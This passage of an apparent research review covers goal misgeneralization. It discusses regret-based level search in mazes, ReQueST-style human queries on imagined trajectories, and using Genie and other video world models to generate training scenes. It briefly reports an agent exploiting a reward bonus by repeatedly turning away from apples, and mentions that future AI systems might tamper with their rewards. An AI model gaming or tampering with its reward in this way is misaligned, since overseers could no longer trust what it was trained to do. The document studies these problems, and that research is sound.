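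Selecting levels by regret avoids impossible mazes, because regret is zero in them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead had the adversary pick the levels where the agent earned the least, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes it collected, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. Agents trained this way did badly everywhere.

### What happened in the mazes

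Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are usually on the same square, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests and uses up a key on each. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has come to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs.

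Measuring regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return, which is impractical in complex environments, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore estimated regret as the agent's highest return so far in a level minus its recent average there. They repeated the experiments with the best possible return, which an algorithm can calculate for such small mazes.

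They also compared two adversaries. One, a form of prioritized level replay, trains the agent on a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and replaces levels in it when it finds others with higher estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also adds altered copies of levels in its collection. In the main experiments, its edits could move walls or the mouse's starting square but not the cheese, so it could make variants of distinguishing mazes it had already found but could not turn other mazes into distinguishing ones.

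The table shows roughly what share of training levels had to be distinguishing before agents learned the intended goal. The smallest nonzero share tested was 0.001%.

| Game | Levels drawn at random | Regret search with estimated maximum | ACCEL with exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 10% | 1% or less | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | Under 1% in most versions | 0.001% |
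| Keys and Chests | 10% | ACCEL did worse than random levels | 0.001% |

The 1% condition in Cheese in the Corner is the clearest comparison. Agents trained on random levels still ran to the corner, while both adversaries produced agents that went for the cheese, whichever way the researchers measured regret. The result at 0.001% is more striking. Going by the published settings, an entire training run would contain only about 16 mazes with the cheese away from the corner, out of some 1.5 million new ones, yet ACCEL could find and copy them often enough to change what the agent learned.

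Training for longer on random levels did not make up for the lack of an adversary. In Cheese on a Dish, agents that trained on random levels for 1.5 billion steps still did worse at the lowest shares than most agents that had trained against an adversary for 200 million. When the dish, which was the proxy goal, was made more prominent by repeating its position in the agent's input, agents trained on random levels became much more likely to pursue it. The change had little effect on agents trained against an adversary.

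The protection was incomplete. When the researchers placed the cheese on each of 122 squares of one maze in turn, some agents failed to collect it from certain squares. The adversaries also became less effective as distinguishing levels became rarer. The second theorem has no such limit because it assumes an adversary that can pick any level, but a real one has to come across a distinguishing level before it can replay or copy it.

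A search can go wrong even in a perfect simulator, as it did in Keys and Chests. Suppose a level has three chests within reach, but the mouse has never opened more than one of them. Its best return so far and its recent average are both about 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although the true figure is close to 2. The mouse rarely does well by luck in these levels because they have so few chests. The adversary therefore passed over the levels that mattered, and ACCEL seems to have made this worse by copying the wrong ones. Using the exact maximum return instead of the mouse's best return so far removed the problem.

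Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, agree that the usual estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and propose an estimate that did better in their experiments. They wanted agents to perform well in unfamiliar levels, so the new estimate would still need testing on a problem like Keys and Chests, where the agent is competent but has the wrong goal.

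### From hand-built levels to generated ones

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using generative models to create levels, but all their experiments used mazes built by ordinary code. Replacing that code with a generative model would change several things the results depend on.

The second theorem covers only levels that the adversary can choose, which here means scenes that the generator can produce. In experiments where the training mazes always had the cheese in the corner and ACCEL could not move it, there were no distinguishing mazes for ACCEL to find, and the agents learned the proxy goal. When ACCEL's edits could put the cheese anywhere, it filled its collection with distinguishing mazes and the agents learned the right goal. A generative model would replace these edits.

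In the maze, though, the researchers knew that they had to move the cheese. A model trained on a huge range of videos is attractive because it might vary the relevant detail without anyone pointing it out. But a model trained on the same one-sided data as the agent, such as videos of tables with only rubbish on them, might never add a half-full cup.

The search also has to be able to revisit a level, so that the adversary can compare the agent's latest attempts with its best one. In the mazes, a level is a short list of positions, and a program can rebuild it exactly thousands of times. Because the rules are fixed, the mouse can always repeat a return it has achieved once. A learned world model doesn't guarantee this. If a glitch made the cheese appear right next to the mouse in one run, that run would set a record that no policy could match without the glitch. The level would then appear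 to have high regret for the rest of training, and the adversary would keep choosing it.

The search also requires extra computation. With either adversary, the agent learned from only about a third of the rollouts, and the rest were used only to measure regret. Training in the two cheese games took 80 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 40. That increase is minor for a maze but could be a serious problem if a large model had to generate a video frame at every step. Li and colleagues study the related problem of training agents when the number of environments is limited. They use a generative model to predict how training in a given environment will change an agent's test scores, which reduces the number of real training runs needed to learn which environments help.

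The hardest assumption to carry over to generated environments seems to be that the reward is reliable on levels that distinguish between goals. Code can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese in a maze, but people or other models have to judge success in a generated kitchen, and some of their judgments will be wrong.

Searching for high regret would magnify such mistakes. If the verdict is wrong in 1% of the scenes and training draws scenes at random, the mistakes probably do limited harm. But a robot that already behaves correctly has no regret in the other 99%, so it appears to fail only where the verdict is wrong. A good adversary would choose those scenes again and again until the robot learned to behave badly in them. ACCEL could build on 16 scenes with wrong verdicts just as well as it built on about 16 useful mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems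 to make better adversaries, which is plausible, but those adversaries would also be better at finding wrong verdicts.

They suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels. He and Dragan's program already works roughly like this, since a person looks at every environment it selects and decides what the car should have done there. One could combine the two approaches by having an adversary search for scenes with high regret and a person check each kind of scene before the robot trains on it. This would be practical if the adversary kept finding the same few kinds of scene, because people would have to check only those, not the millions of scenes it passed over.

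## Asking people about situations imagined by a learned model

In He and Dragan's work, a program chose which motorway layouts to show a person, but someone had to program the simulated motorway first. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used a learned model instead in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST, is the closest precedent for the proposal. It searches the model for situations that should reveal what a user wants, shows them to the user, and trains a reward function on the user's judgments.

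### The trolley example

Reddy and colleagues explain the idea with the trolley problem. A train is heading for some people, and the conductor can divert it to another track. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, wants the train to hit as few people as possible. The deontologist in this example thinks it is wrong to steer the train into anyone, even to save others.

The two theories usually agree. An agent following either one diverts the train if the other track is empty, and lets it continue if the current track has fewer people on it than the other. A reward function learned from such cases could follow either theory. The theories disagree only when the current track has more people on it and the other track isn't empty, which is rare. ReQueST is designed to construct that case instead of waiting for it to come up.

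### How the search works

ReQueST has three steps.

1. Train a generative model on recordings of behaviour. The model gives a probability p(τ) to any trajectory τ, meaning a sequence of states and actions. It multiplies the probability of the first state by the probability of each later state, given the state and action before it.
2. Search for a trajectory worth asking about, and have the user mark each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Train several neural networks to predict these labels, then repeat.
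3. When the user is satisfied with the predictions, let the agent act. It simulates possible actions in the world model and picks those with the highest predicted reward.

The search in the second step looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) stands for how useful the user's answer would be, log p(τ) for how realistic the trajectory is, and λ for how much realism counts. Ideally, J would be the improvement in the final agent, but that is impossible to compute in practice. Reddy and colleagues therefore use four substitutes, and generate a separate query with each:

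- *Uncertainty:* the networks disagree about the labels.
- *High predicted reward:* the networks rate the behaviour as very good, perhaps wrongly.
- *Low predicted reward:* the networks expect the behaviour to be unsafe. Ordinary recordings contain few examples of this.
- *Novelty:* the trajectory is far from those the user has already labelled.

Let pᵢ be the probabilities that network i gives to the three labels for a step, and let p̄ be their average over all the networks. The networks' disagreement about the step is the average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This average equals the entropy of p̄ minus the average entropy of the pᵢ, so it is the same as the information gain defined earlier if each network counts as an equally likely goal hypothesis.

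If two networks assign 95% probability to opposite labels for a clip of the robot pouring away the tea, their disagreement is 0.71 bits, as in the earlier cup example. If both assign 50% to each label, the disagreement is 0 bits because their predictions are identical.

All the networks learn from the same labels and differ only in their random starting weights, so they can all make the same mistake. In one experiment, an agent had to move up and to the right to reach a goal region. The networks at first predicted that continuing past the goal in that direction would earn even more reward. The search for situations with high predicted reward exposed this mistake when it turned up the far corner, which the user labeled neutral.

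### What the experiments found

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that supply the labels. In the first test, a network had to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4, although the training environment contained only 5 to 9. In the second, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. The third test used Car Racing, a video game seen from above.

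ReQueST did better in all three tests than two methods that collected labels in the training environment itself, one using the behaviour that currently had the highest predicted reward and the other using random behaviour. The difference was largest in the navigation test, where the agents trained with the other two methods never succeeded and fell 75% of the time into a trap they had hardly ever come across in training. ReQueST's agent always avoided the trap.

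Searching also worked better than showing the user random samples from the generative model. It needed fewer labels for digits and navigation and produced a clearly better driver in Car Racing. The four kinds of query mattered to different degrees. Leaving out the uncertainty queries hurt most clearly in navigation, while performance in Car Racing dropped most without the queries for low predicted reward.

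In the digit and navigation tests, ReQueST did better than the simpler methods only when the test environment differed from the training environment. When the two were the same, it did no better and sometimes did worse. The generators in these tests also covered situations that the agent's training lacked, because the researchers trained the image model on all ten digits, wrote the navigation model by hand, and let the search put the agent anywhere on the map. These tests therefore don't show that the search would work with a generator trained on the same one-sided data as the agent. In Car Racing, ReQueST did better even though the training and test environments were the same, mostly because the other methods produced less varied clips and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

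### Informative or realistic

Reddy and colleagues also varied λ. At λ = 0, the search ignores the realism term. They use λ = ∞ to mean that the search can choose only the actions and, in some tests, the starting state, while the world model predicts everything that follows.

The best value of λ was different in each test. For digits, it was an intermediate value. In navigation, λ = 0 worked and λ = ∞ failed, though the researchers had designed the task to produce this result as a check. In Car Racing, λ = ∞ was best. Finite values of λ, even high ones, tended to produce incomprehensible clips there, so the researchers also had to start each clip from a real frame of the game.

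Searching for situations where the networks disagree conflicts with keeping those situations likely under the generator, because the networks and the generator both learn from ordinary situations. The networks agree where they were trained on many labels, so the search leads to unfamiliar scenes. The generator gives these scenes a low probability and predicts them less reliably. The resulting distortions, such as a smeared cup, can themselves cause disagreement because the networks were not trained on them.

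The following table uses made-up numbers to show how λ changes which scene the search selects. The highest score in each column is in bold.

| Scene | J | log p | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with only rubbish | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.1 | **−0.4** |
| Half-full cup | 0.7 | −10 | 0.7 | **0.2** | −1.3 |
| Smear that is half cup, half napkin | 1.0 | −40 | **1.0** | −1.0 | −7.0 |

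The search selects the smear if realism has too little weight, and an ordinary table if it has too much. Any λ between 0.01 and about 0.09 would select the cup in this example, but developers wouldn't know that range in advance.

A deeper problem is that a low probability can mean either that a scene is impossible or that it is merely rare. Somebody's heart medication on the table is realistic, but the formula penalises it for being unusual. It would probably be better to penalise unlikely physics, such as a cup that empties itself, more heavily than unusual starting scenes. The two are separate factors in p(τ), so a search could weight them differently. The Car Racing setup enforced the physics strictly, but it also allowed only starting scenes that had occurred.

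### Real people and a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. Their agent moved around a small arena and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. In another, a standard reinforcement learning agent's reward signal depended on the distance between two red blocks, so the agent could raise its reward by eating apples or by pushing the blocks apart.

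Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arenas, and the researchers trained the world models on the recordings. Labelling took only 10 more person-hours. A contractor watched short generated clips and drew a curve for each one showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and a search produced another 200.

In the version with the edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of the ReQueST falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent learned to eat all three, but only after falling more than 900 times. In the version with the blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart and barely ate any apples, while the ReQueST agent did the intended task.

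This is good evidence that people can teach a reward function through generated video, but weaker evidence for searching for situations that distinguish between possible goals. Rahtz and colleagues searched for clips with very high or very low predicted reward, which can expose errors in the current reward model, rather than for clips on which two plausible reward models disagree. Performance also levelled off after about 250 labelled clips, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

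The agent found a new proxy goal. The labels rewarded being near an apple, so the researchers added a bonus for eating one. The agent received this bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. Losing sight of a nearby apple also met this condition, so the agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, and then looked back to do it again.

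### Later versions of the method

These experiments predate today's video models, and later work has revived parts of the method. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) describe the closest successor, DROPJ, in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They returned to Car Racing, this time with real users, and found that the ReQueST search took more than three minutes to produce each 50-step clip, so a user would have had to wait about four hours for the 75 clips used for one of ReQueST's best reward models.

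Kazantzidis and colleagues replaced the search with a person who drove inside the learned simulator for five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Clips from these drives were more varied than the ones ReQueST found and led to somewhat better driving, although the statistical evidence was weak. This is a practical shortcut for known dangers such as grass, but it doesn't help with proxy goals that nobody has thought of, because the driver has to know what to try.

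DROPJ still uses a small world model trained on one game. *StressDream* (2026) steers modern video world models towards pessimistic outcomes. This resembles ReQueST's search for low predicted reward, but StressDream keeps the robot's actions the same and changes how the world responds. A learned reward model scores the results instead of a person.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) came closer to generating situations that distinguish between goals. The team created scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, such as "pick up the bottle" when there are several bottles and at least one is unsafe to handle. A robot that only matches the words and one that also aims for safety could act differently. But the team used the scenes to test finished policies, and a language model selected the scenes using a checklist.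 Nobody seems to have combined ReQueST's search for disagreement with a modern video generator and human labels.

### Images that two classifiers read differently

Research on human vision offers a useful comparison. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, wanted to know which neural networks recognise images in the way people do. Ordinary test images hardly help, since all good networks label most of them correctly. The researchers therefore made images on which two networks disagree, starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step. For networks A and B and the digits 3 and 7, they maximised

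min{ p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

The score is high only if A is confident that the image contains a 3 and no 7, and B is confident that it contains a 7 and no 3. At least one of them must then be wrong, whatever people see in the image.

Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and in 100 ordinary digits. A network that had learned what each digit looks like, not just how to tell digits apart, matched their ratings best. On the ordinary digits alone, several of the other networks matched people better. In a similar experiment with 60 people and photographs of objects, a network that had partly learned what images look like again matched best. In both experiments, even the best network predicted a person's ratings less well than the average of the other people's ratings did.

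When both networks had learned only to tell digits apart, the images usually looked meaningless to people. Golan and colleagues had used no generator to keep the images realistic, so this is roughly what λ = 0 produces. The ratings were still informative because people could give every digit a low probability, which counted against both networks. If people had been forced to choose between 3 and 7, their answers would have been close to guesses and might have favoured one network by chance. People who judge a robot's behaviour also need to be able to answer "neither", since that answer may mean that the intended goal isn't among the hypotheses.

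### Whether people can judge flawed footage

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could assume a reliable reward in distinguishing situations, but in ReQueST a person has to supply it, often from poor video. In the 3D experiment, the footage was only 96 pixels wide, apples flickered in and out of view, and some scenes became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to ignore apples that were only partly visible and to draw a 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening. This made the labels more consistent, but 0 was also the label for a clear view without any apples, so the reward model learned to treat garbled footage as harmless. The researchers suspect that poor video caused most of the model's mistakes.

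Kazantzidis and colleagues let people skip unclear clips instead. Two people each compared the same 600 pairs of clips, and their answers are the best evidence on this question.

| | Pairs | Same answer | Only one person answered | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skipped | 172 | – | – | – |
| At least one clip showed unsafe driving | 325 | 287 | 32 | 6 |
| Both clips showed safe driving | 103 | 75 | 6 | 22 |

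Where both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that involved unsafe driving and on 23% of the others. Disagreement about unsafe driving matters more because DROPJ is more sensitive to errors in those answers. When the researchers deliberately changed 60% of the answers about safe driving, its performance fell only slightly. When they changed answers about unsafe driving, it partly tolerated error rates of up to 10% but failed above 15%.

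The 2% figure is probably too optimistic for distinguishing situations. It leaves out the 29% of pairs that both people skipped, often because of visual errors or ambiguity. The clips were also a random sample from ordinary and reckless drives, whereas a search for disagreement favours borderline cases. In the original Car Racing experiment, the uncertainty queries showed the car slowing down at the edge of the road. The two people in the later study often disagreed about such cases, where the car was close to the grass or only partly on it.

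Sharper video should reduce the number of clips that people skip because of visual errors. It won't make borderline cases clearer, and it may make mistakes harder to notice. A contractor can see that a shimmering apple is wrong, but may not notice that a sharp cup has moved ten centimetres.

### Whether the verdict holds in reality

A person can judge a clip correctly even if the real event would have gone differently. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "outcome preservation" for whether a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real one would. Researchers often measure outcome preservation separately from what the clip shows. In *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), raters judge only the outcome on screen. In *WorldSimProbe* (2026), three raters see each generated video next to the reference video and score how well it reproduces the robot's behaviour.

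A person's label on an imagined video can help a robot learn its goal even if the video gets the physics wrong, as long as the label is about the outcome shown. If a clip shows a robot pouring tea down the sink while the tea's owner is at the door, "that was wrong" is a useful label even if a real robot would have dropped the cup. The label is misleading when it is used to judge an action whose consequences the model got wrong. For example, if the robot puts the cup half over the edge of the table and the video shows it staying there, a viewer might approve, and the robot would learn to put cups where they will fall.

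Most of the evidence concerns how often a robot succeeds. The Gemini Robotics Team had people score generated rollouts of eight policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The scores ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates in the generated rollouts were lower than in real trials. The accuracy of people's scores depends heavily on the world model. In *RoboScape* (2025), the success rates people assigned to generated rollouts correlated with the true rates at 0.953 for one world model and at a far lower level for two others.

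Developers can also let a model do the judging, as Google DeepMind does for its game-playing agent SIMA 2. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), GPT-5 judged generated videos of six robot policies, and the resulting success rates correlated at 0.983 with the real ones. Judgments of individual videos are much less reliable. In *WorldLine* (2026), a smaller model that judged success from generated videos was right at most 74% of the time.

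These figures are compatible because errors on individual clips can cancel out in an average. Suppose a judge gets 26% of successes and 26% of failures wrong. A policy with a true success rate of 80% will appear to succeed 64% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% will appear to succeed 45% of the time. The apparent rate is always 0.26 + 0.48 × the true rate, so the correlation across policies would be perfect even though 26% of the verdicts were wrong. Such a judge is good enough for comparing policies, but not for training on a few distinguishing situations, where each label matters.

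Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, trained reward models to choose the best of five short action sequences for a simulated robot arm. The models chose correctly 51% of the time with recordings of what each sequence did, 33% with generated videos, and 30% with only the starting image. The generated videos added only three percentage points, which suggests that they often got the decisive details wrong.

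Agreement may also get worse during training. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies can inaccurately evaluate a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. Training on generated scenes could easily produce such a policy.

People might also judge more harshly when they know a clip is artificial. *SC3-Eval* (2026) guards against this by mixing real and generated clips in random order at the same resolution. But all these studies measure whether a robot completed a stated task. They don't test whether someone who says "leave the cup" about a clip would say the same in their own kitchen.

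### When people disagree

Two people may disagree because one of them overlooked something, and a second look can fix that. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried an automatic check that flags an answer for a second look when it differs from what a group of reward models predicts. It easily caught clear oversights. In a distinguishing situation, however, all the reward models may share the proxy goal, and the check would then flag the answer that corrects them. The person should therefore make the final decision.

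Other disagreements are about where to draw a line. The second person in the Car Racing study was more lenient about driving near the grass, and the car trained on that person's answers drove slightly closer to it, which did little harm. The value gap is similarly small if only a sip of cold tea is left in the cup, and developers can do without a label. Reddy and colleagues suggest treating such cases as a sign of progress. Once the clips with the most uncertain network predictions are also ambiguous to the user, the user can consider stopping.

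Asking people for their reasons also helps. A person may say "leave the cup" because its owner is coming back or because the robot should never touch cups, and the answer alone doesn't show which. In DROPJ, people judge whether each clip is safe before they say which is better, and preferences based on safety get more weight. In Car Racing, this significantly reduced the time spent on the grass compared with using plain preferences, but it also reduced speed somewhat.

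Some situations are too complicated for a person to judge at all. Reddy and colleagues give the example of running a public transport system, where the effects of a decision may take years to appear. Rahtz and colleagues point out that future AI systems might tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognise. A clearer clip would not help much in either case.

In the trolley problem, a consequentialist and a deontologist can both see exactly what is happening and still consistently give opposite answers. DROPJ records a preference for one clip as a number near 1, a preference for the other as a number near 0, and indifference as 0.5. Averaging the two people's answers gives 0.5, so the reward function would treat the two tracks as equally good, which neither person believes. More clips or labels would not change this, so somebody has to decide whose goal the system should follow.

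## Steering interactive video world models

Someone has to create the scene before anyone can judge what a robot should do with the tea. ReQueST searched models of one racing game or one small arena, so it could only rearrange what those worlds already contained. Newer video models can start from almost any written description. But a kitchen with an empty cup or a closed front door wouldn't distinguish the two goals, so the proposal depends on which parts of a generated world developers can control.

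### How the Genie models work

Google DeepMind's first Genie model, from 2024, learned from videos of two-dimensional games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. During training, one network compared each frame with the next and reduced the difference to one of eight codes, known as latent actions. A second network then predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so training favoured codes for whatever the earlier frames didn't already reveal, which in a platform game is mostly what the player did. After training, a person could play by picking a code at each frame.

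This method makes ordinary video usable, but nobody assigns meanings to the codes, so a developer has to try each one to find out what it does. A code could also represent a change that the player didn't cause. In kitchen footage, for example, the least predictable change might be the owner walking back in, and pressing a button might then make her enter the room.

Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, introduced a successor that builds three-dimensional worlds from a single image and responds to a keyboard and mouse. It produces each frame as follows:

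1. An encoder compresses the latest frame into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, takes the compressed frames so far and the player's action. It produces the next compressed frame by diffusion, which means starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps.
3. A decoder turns the result into a picture, and the new frame joins the history.

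To make the model follow the player's actions more closely, Parker-Holder and colleagues use a technique called classifier-free guidance. In its standard form, the model makes one prediction without the action, p₀, and one with it, pₐ, and combines them as

p₀ + w × (pₐ − p₀)

With w above 1, this exaggerates the difference the action makes. It doesn't always suffice. The outtakes include a character that does parkour instead of snowboarding and a ghost that appears in a garden while the player does nothing. In the kitchen, a model trained mostly on videos of people clearing tables might move the robot's arm towards the cup even when the policy has chosen to leave it. A developer could then mistake a bias in the generator for the robot's goal.

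Genie 3 accepts a text description directly and generates 24 frames per second, fast enough for real-time use. It also introduced what Parker-Holder and Fruchter call promptable world events, which let a user change the weather or add an object or character by typing a request while the simulation runs.

Genie 4 adds a planner for more complicated events. According to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026), the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a request into smaller steps, tracks the scene as Genie generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. Google gave trusted testers access in October 2026. On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced the model's release to eligible subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan.

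### What a developer can control

The following table shows how control has grown. None of the four models has a setting for the rules of its world.

| Model | Starting scene | Events during the run | The agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | Image | None | Eight learned codes |
| Genie 2 | Image | None | Keyboard and mouse |
| Genie 3 | Text or image | Typed requests | Mainly navigation |
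| Genie 4 | Text or image | Typed requests, with Gemini planning the steps | Navigation, and text captions in a robotics demonstration |

**The starting scene** is the easiest part to control, and the half-full cup example needs little other control. An image gives firmer control than text because a developer can photograph a cup of tea on a table and use the photo as the first frame. With text, even the number of objects can be uncertain. One prompt that Hadsell and colleagues published with Genie 4 specifies exactly two axolotls, repeats the number near the end and rules out extra legs. Their announcement shows selected examples and gives no success rates.

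A photograph controls only what is in view. When the robot turns around, the model generates the rest of the room, and it may put a closed door where the developer imagined an open one. The evidence that the owner is coming back should therefore be visible in the first frame.

**Events** are useful when the right action depends on something that happens later, such as the owner leaving for work while the robot is still clearing up. They also make it harder to compare two robots fairly. Suppose Gemini has planned for the owner to return once the napkins are gone. If a robot that empties the table starts with the cup, Gemini might revise the plan so that the owner returns sooner or not at all, and the two robots would no longer face the same situation. Sending a simple event at the same frame in every run would reduce this problem. But too many edits could spoil the scene, since objects in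 Genie 4 can drift more after several complex requests.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that **the agent can perform only a limited range of actions directly**, and that it doesn't necessarily carry out the wider range of possible events itself. If a developer types "the robot pours away the tea", Genie may show that, but the developer has then made the choice the policy was supposed to make.

In their tests of Genie 3, an agent pursued its goals through navigation actions, which could take a robot to the sink but couldn't lift a cup. Some proxy goals require only navigation. For example, Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to follow its partner, and any street where the partner walked the wrong way would distinguish that goal from the intended one. Genie would have to simulate the partner well, which is difficult because even Genie 4 is still weak at simulating interactions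 between several agents.

For object-handling tasks, Hadsell and colleagues show an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders the scene. Developers could use this setup to compare two planners, one told to throw away rubbish and the other told to empty the table. They would learn what each planner would do with the cup, but not what a robot's own movement policy would do, because Genie supplies the movements. The Gemini Robotics Team's Veo-based simulator is better suited to testing movement policies because it runs actual robot policies.

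A video world model learns the rules of its simulated world from its training videos. A prompt can change how things look without changing how they behave. One example prompt for Genie 4 describes a river of translucent blue glass, but the model determines whether the river flows like water or shatters when hit.

This matters because some goals lead to different behavior only when the odds change, as with the two reward functions that led to the same behavior as long as 10% of trips to the sink ended in a spill. A programmer can change that figure to 50% in a hand-built simulator, but a developer who asks Genie for a wet floor may get a shiny floor on which nobody ever slips. The developer can find out the odds only by counting spills over many runs. Estimating a 10% spill rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 runs.

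### Training SIMA 2 in generated streets

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) showed that an agent can learn inside a world generated by an interactive video model. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a version of Gemini that receives video frames and an instruction and responds with keyboard and mouse actions. It learned to do this in video games and research environments before the researchers placed it in photorealistic scenes from Genie 3.

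The researchers divided the scenes into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved finding the way to something, such as a lollipop in a candy store. After each attempt, another Gemini model scored the video from 0 to 100 using a rubric that covered whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counted as a success. The researchers had adjusted the rubric to agree with people's preferences on a small set of recorded attempts. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

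The agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although the agent had not trained in any of Genie's natural scenes. The SIMA Team calls this a preliminary example of an agent learning in a universal world model, which seems fair.

This is evidence that training in generated scenes can change a policy and that the change can carry over to quite different generated scenes. Genie 3 also produced the test scenes, so the result doesn't show whether the change would carry over to the real world. The scores also appear to come from the same kind of reward model that guided the training, so part of the improvement may reflect the agent learning what that model rewards.

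The goal in the experiment was also unambiguous, because every instruction stated it. A test of goal misgeneralization would need training scenes in which the instruction fits two goals. For example, if the lollipop had been on the counter in every urban scene, the agent might have learned to go to the counter.

The Gemini model that sets tasks for SIMA 2 could help to build such tests. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, this separate model made up tasks for the agent and received its results. When the agent struggled with the crafting menu, the model gave it more practice there. The SIMA Team can change the kind of task the model proposes by rewording its prompt. Developers could therefore prompt it for tasks in which two named goals conflict, though the researchers used it only to improve the agent's skills.

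### Choosing what to practise in an imagined game

SIMA 2 trained on scenes that people had chosen. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a program to choose them. Its method, IMAC, runs the kind of regret-based search that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in hand-built mazes, but inside a learned world model.

They used seven games, including CoinRun and a maze game. For each game they recorded a million steps of play from 200 levels, by a mix of expert, mediocre and random players. They trained a diffusion model to predict the next 64-by-64-pixel frame from the previous four frames and actions, and a separate network to predict rewards and the end of the game. They then froze both models and trained the agent entirely on play generated by them.

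In IMAC, a "level" consists of a starting frame from the recordings and a number of steps to imagine, between 5 and 22. Half the time, the program tries a new starting frame and length at random. The other half, it returns to a level with a high score. The score depends on how often the agent does better than it expected. At each step, the surprise is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and V the agent's own estimate of future reward. The program adds up the positive surprises, giving less weight to later ones, and ignores the negative ones.

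Güzel and colleagues tested the agents in the real games, on levels that were not in the recordings. The table shows average returns over three training runs. The first column of results shows the best of six methods that learn directly from the recordings.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model with random starts and lengths | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
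| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Nearly all of IMAC's advantage came from choosing what to practise. With random starts and lengths for the imagined runs, training in the world model worked about as well as the best method without one, and slightly worse in two games. Güzel and colleagues show how IMAC's choices changed in CoinRun, where it began to favour much longer imagined runs after about 4 million of the 5 million training steps.

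These results from the real games are encouraging for skills, but they don't show that the agents learned the right goals. An agent that only runs right would also do well in new levels of standard CoinRun. IMAC also has very little control over its worlds. It can't move a coin or add an object, and it can start only from recorded frames, so training would be one-sided if the recordings were.

### A generator that aims for regret

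IMAC's score may also be a poor guide to finding situations that distinguish between goals. It is close to a standard estimate of regret, which Mead and colleagues criticise because it gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, while hard levels are usually those where it does worse.

For example, suppose the mouse that runs to the corner enters a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and its estimate of future reward is still 0.9 as it reaches the corner. When no reward comes, the surprise is about −0.9. IMAC's score does not count this surprise, so the maze scores near 0 even though it is the kind of maze the mouse needs.

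Mead and colleagues propose an estimate called maximised negative advantage. In simplified form, it is the highest total reward the agent could have expected at any point in the run (rewards so far plus estimated future reward) minus the total it actually got. The mouse's maze would score 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

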